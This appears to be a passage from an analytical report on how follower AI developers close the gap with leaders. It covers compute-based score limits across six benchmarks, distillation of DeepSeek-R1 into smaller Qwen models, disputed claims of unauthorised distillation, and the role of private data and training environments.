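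They collected results for about 5,000 open-weight models and tested about 2,400 more, including some from as late as March 2026. For each of six tests they fitted a curve of the form

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·z)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constant y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The curve is fitted so that about 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute score below it, so it estimates what a very good developer can reach with that compute, ignoring a few exceptional results.

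They then divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025 and checked whether the curve from one period still fit the models in the next. If later developers were getting more from the same compute, more than 2 per cent of the new models would score above the old curve.

| Test | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ operations | Did the limit move? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | little |
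| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | little |
| BBH (reasoning) | 70% | little |
| MuSR (reasoning over long texts) | 54% | little |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% | yes, upwards |

For scale, DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1.

On four of the six tests, later developers did not get noticeably better results from the same pre-training compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have stayed below the leader's limit on those tests, whatever it did in post-training. In mathematics, though, better post-training raised the limit.

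Base models are already closer to the limit on some benchmarks than on others, which helps explain the difference. On MMLU-Pro, they score almost as well as the best post-trained models with similar compute, so post-training can add little. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, they score far below those models, so post-training can add more. In the T5 experiments of 2021, extra examples similarly improved skills but did little for stored facts.

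When Zhang, Jin and colleagues added the newest models, the limit in mathematics rose mainly for high-compute models, which helped well-resourced developers most. They saw little sign of a general rise for models with less compute.

Another of their results seems to contradict this, but it holds the number of parameters constant and lets compute vary. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so a recent 13-billion-parameter model may have been trained with many times the compute of an old one. Larger models still kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro.

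The share of models above a curve depends on which models people submit, so a large number of mediocre new models could hide a few that rose above it. This is less of a concern here because even the best of the newer models mostly stayed below the old curves outside mathematics. The two later comparisons between periods also cover only about six months each, so a slow improvement would be hard to see.

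If the result holds, it limits how widely one can apply the fast catch-up rates reported for composite test scores. Some of the fall in cost those rates describe may come from mathematics and similar tasks, where post-training helps most.

Leaked test questions may also have contributed to progress in mathematics. To check for this, Zhang, Jin and colleagues used one mathematics test to predict 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition. Models released after the competition, which could have trained on its questions, scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The check can't rule out a small effect, and it didn't cover MATH Level 5.

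### When the leader's model writes the examples

A follower doesn't have to collect its own examples if it can train on answers generated by the leader's model, a form of distillation. It can then increase its dataset as fast as it can pay for answers, and a better leading model supplies better examples.

In early experiments from 2023, models trained to imitate a stronger model picked up its style more than its ability. Results with reasoning models in 2025 were much better, at least on tests with checkable answers.

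Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
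| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model came within 3 points of R1 on MATH and within 10 on AIME and GPQA. The four smaller models had different base models but received the same fine-tuning, so they can also be compared with each other. The 7-billion-parameter model was 1.5 points behind the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH, 17 behind on AIME and 13 behind on GPQA. Distillation therefore removed most of the larger model's lead on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but left much of it on the other two. Because the models were all fine-tuned on the same amount of data, these results can't show how many more examples the smaller model would need to match the larger one.

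Epoch AI also compared the distilled models with others that had more pre-training. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for the same score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. The saving seems to be smaller across a wide range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving.

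From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the leader's general abilities with several times less compute, but doesn't make up for having ten times less. The guess is based on a few cases that used different measures. It fits Wang and Heckel's finding that a distilled model's lead came from more than familiarity with the task.

The leading developers object to others distilling their models without permission. In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

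Both numbers should be read with caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and benefits if people attribute those companies' progress to copying. Outsiders can't check its usage records. The token count depends directly on the assumed length of each exchange, and exchanges vary in value as much as other examples do. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show how much MiniMax's models improved from the exchanges.

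Some outsiders have looked for signs of copying by comparing which words and phrases each model uses unusually often. This evidence could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to text from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give it.

Distillation also has limits that more examples don't remove. It mainly helps a follower get close to the model it copies. To go further, the follower needs its own data or methods, and reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. The leader can also withhold its best models, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers.

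Time also limits how quickly a follower can catch up, however many training examples it has. If it starts copying on the day of release and needs three months for a new training run, it will be at least three months behind when it finishes. That is most of the four-month lag Epoch AI measured.

### Data that followers cannot download

Leaders may also have data that a rival can't buy or copy, such as records of how customers use a product, labels written by paid experts, and training environments. A training environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a program, in which a model acts and receives a score.

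Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a polemical preprint from March, that a company can get a lasting advantage only from the data it collects while its models are in use and the private data on which it fine-tunes them. Pre-training text comes mostly from the public internet, which Grogan calls a shared commons.

The first half of the argument is overstated. Web pages are public, but selecting and filtering them well takes skill and money, and a company can keep its results secret. The small-model experiment with text collections from 2019 to 2025 suggests that such filtering can improve a model as much as a lot of extra compute would.

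Grogan also treats DeepSeek-R1 as proof that expensive pre-training gives no lasting advantage. R1 reportedly cost under 6 million dollars, while Amodei had projected costs of 5 to 10 billion for leading models. This compares the cost of catching up with a forecast of the cost of getting ahead. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and speculatively estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute. Matching a leader a few months later with a tenth of the compute is impressive, but to be expected of a follower that benefits from others' discoveries. The results developers can reach on MMLU-Pro also still depend on pre-training compute.

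The second half is more plausible. Grogan notes that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and relied more on post-training. If post-training now produces more of the improvement, post-training data matters more, and much of it is private.

The way people use open-weight models may also limit what developers learn from that use. AISI lists as a benefit that a company can run these models privately, without sending data back to the developer. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 were open-weight on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. But when another company hosts a model, the usage records go to the host. An open-weight model can therefore be very popular without giving its developer much new data, which weakens the loop in which more users lead to a better model.

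Measurements of the value of private data are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues found that extra examples from Baseten's customers lowered loss on those customers' own tasks, such as leasing. This gives a customer a lead only if its rivals can't collect similar examples, and a competitor in the leasing business presumably can draw them from its own leases.

The base model 801-30B-A3B's lead over Qwen3 in software repair may have come from training environments, since its pre-training data included records of AI agents working on software projects. But the two models also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of the records, the developers would have to pre-train the same model without them and measure how many training examples it then needed to catch up.
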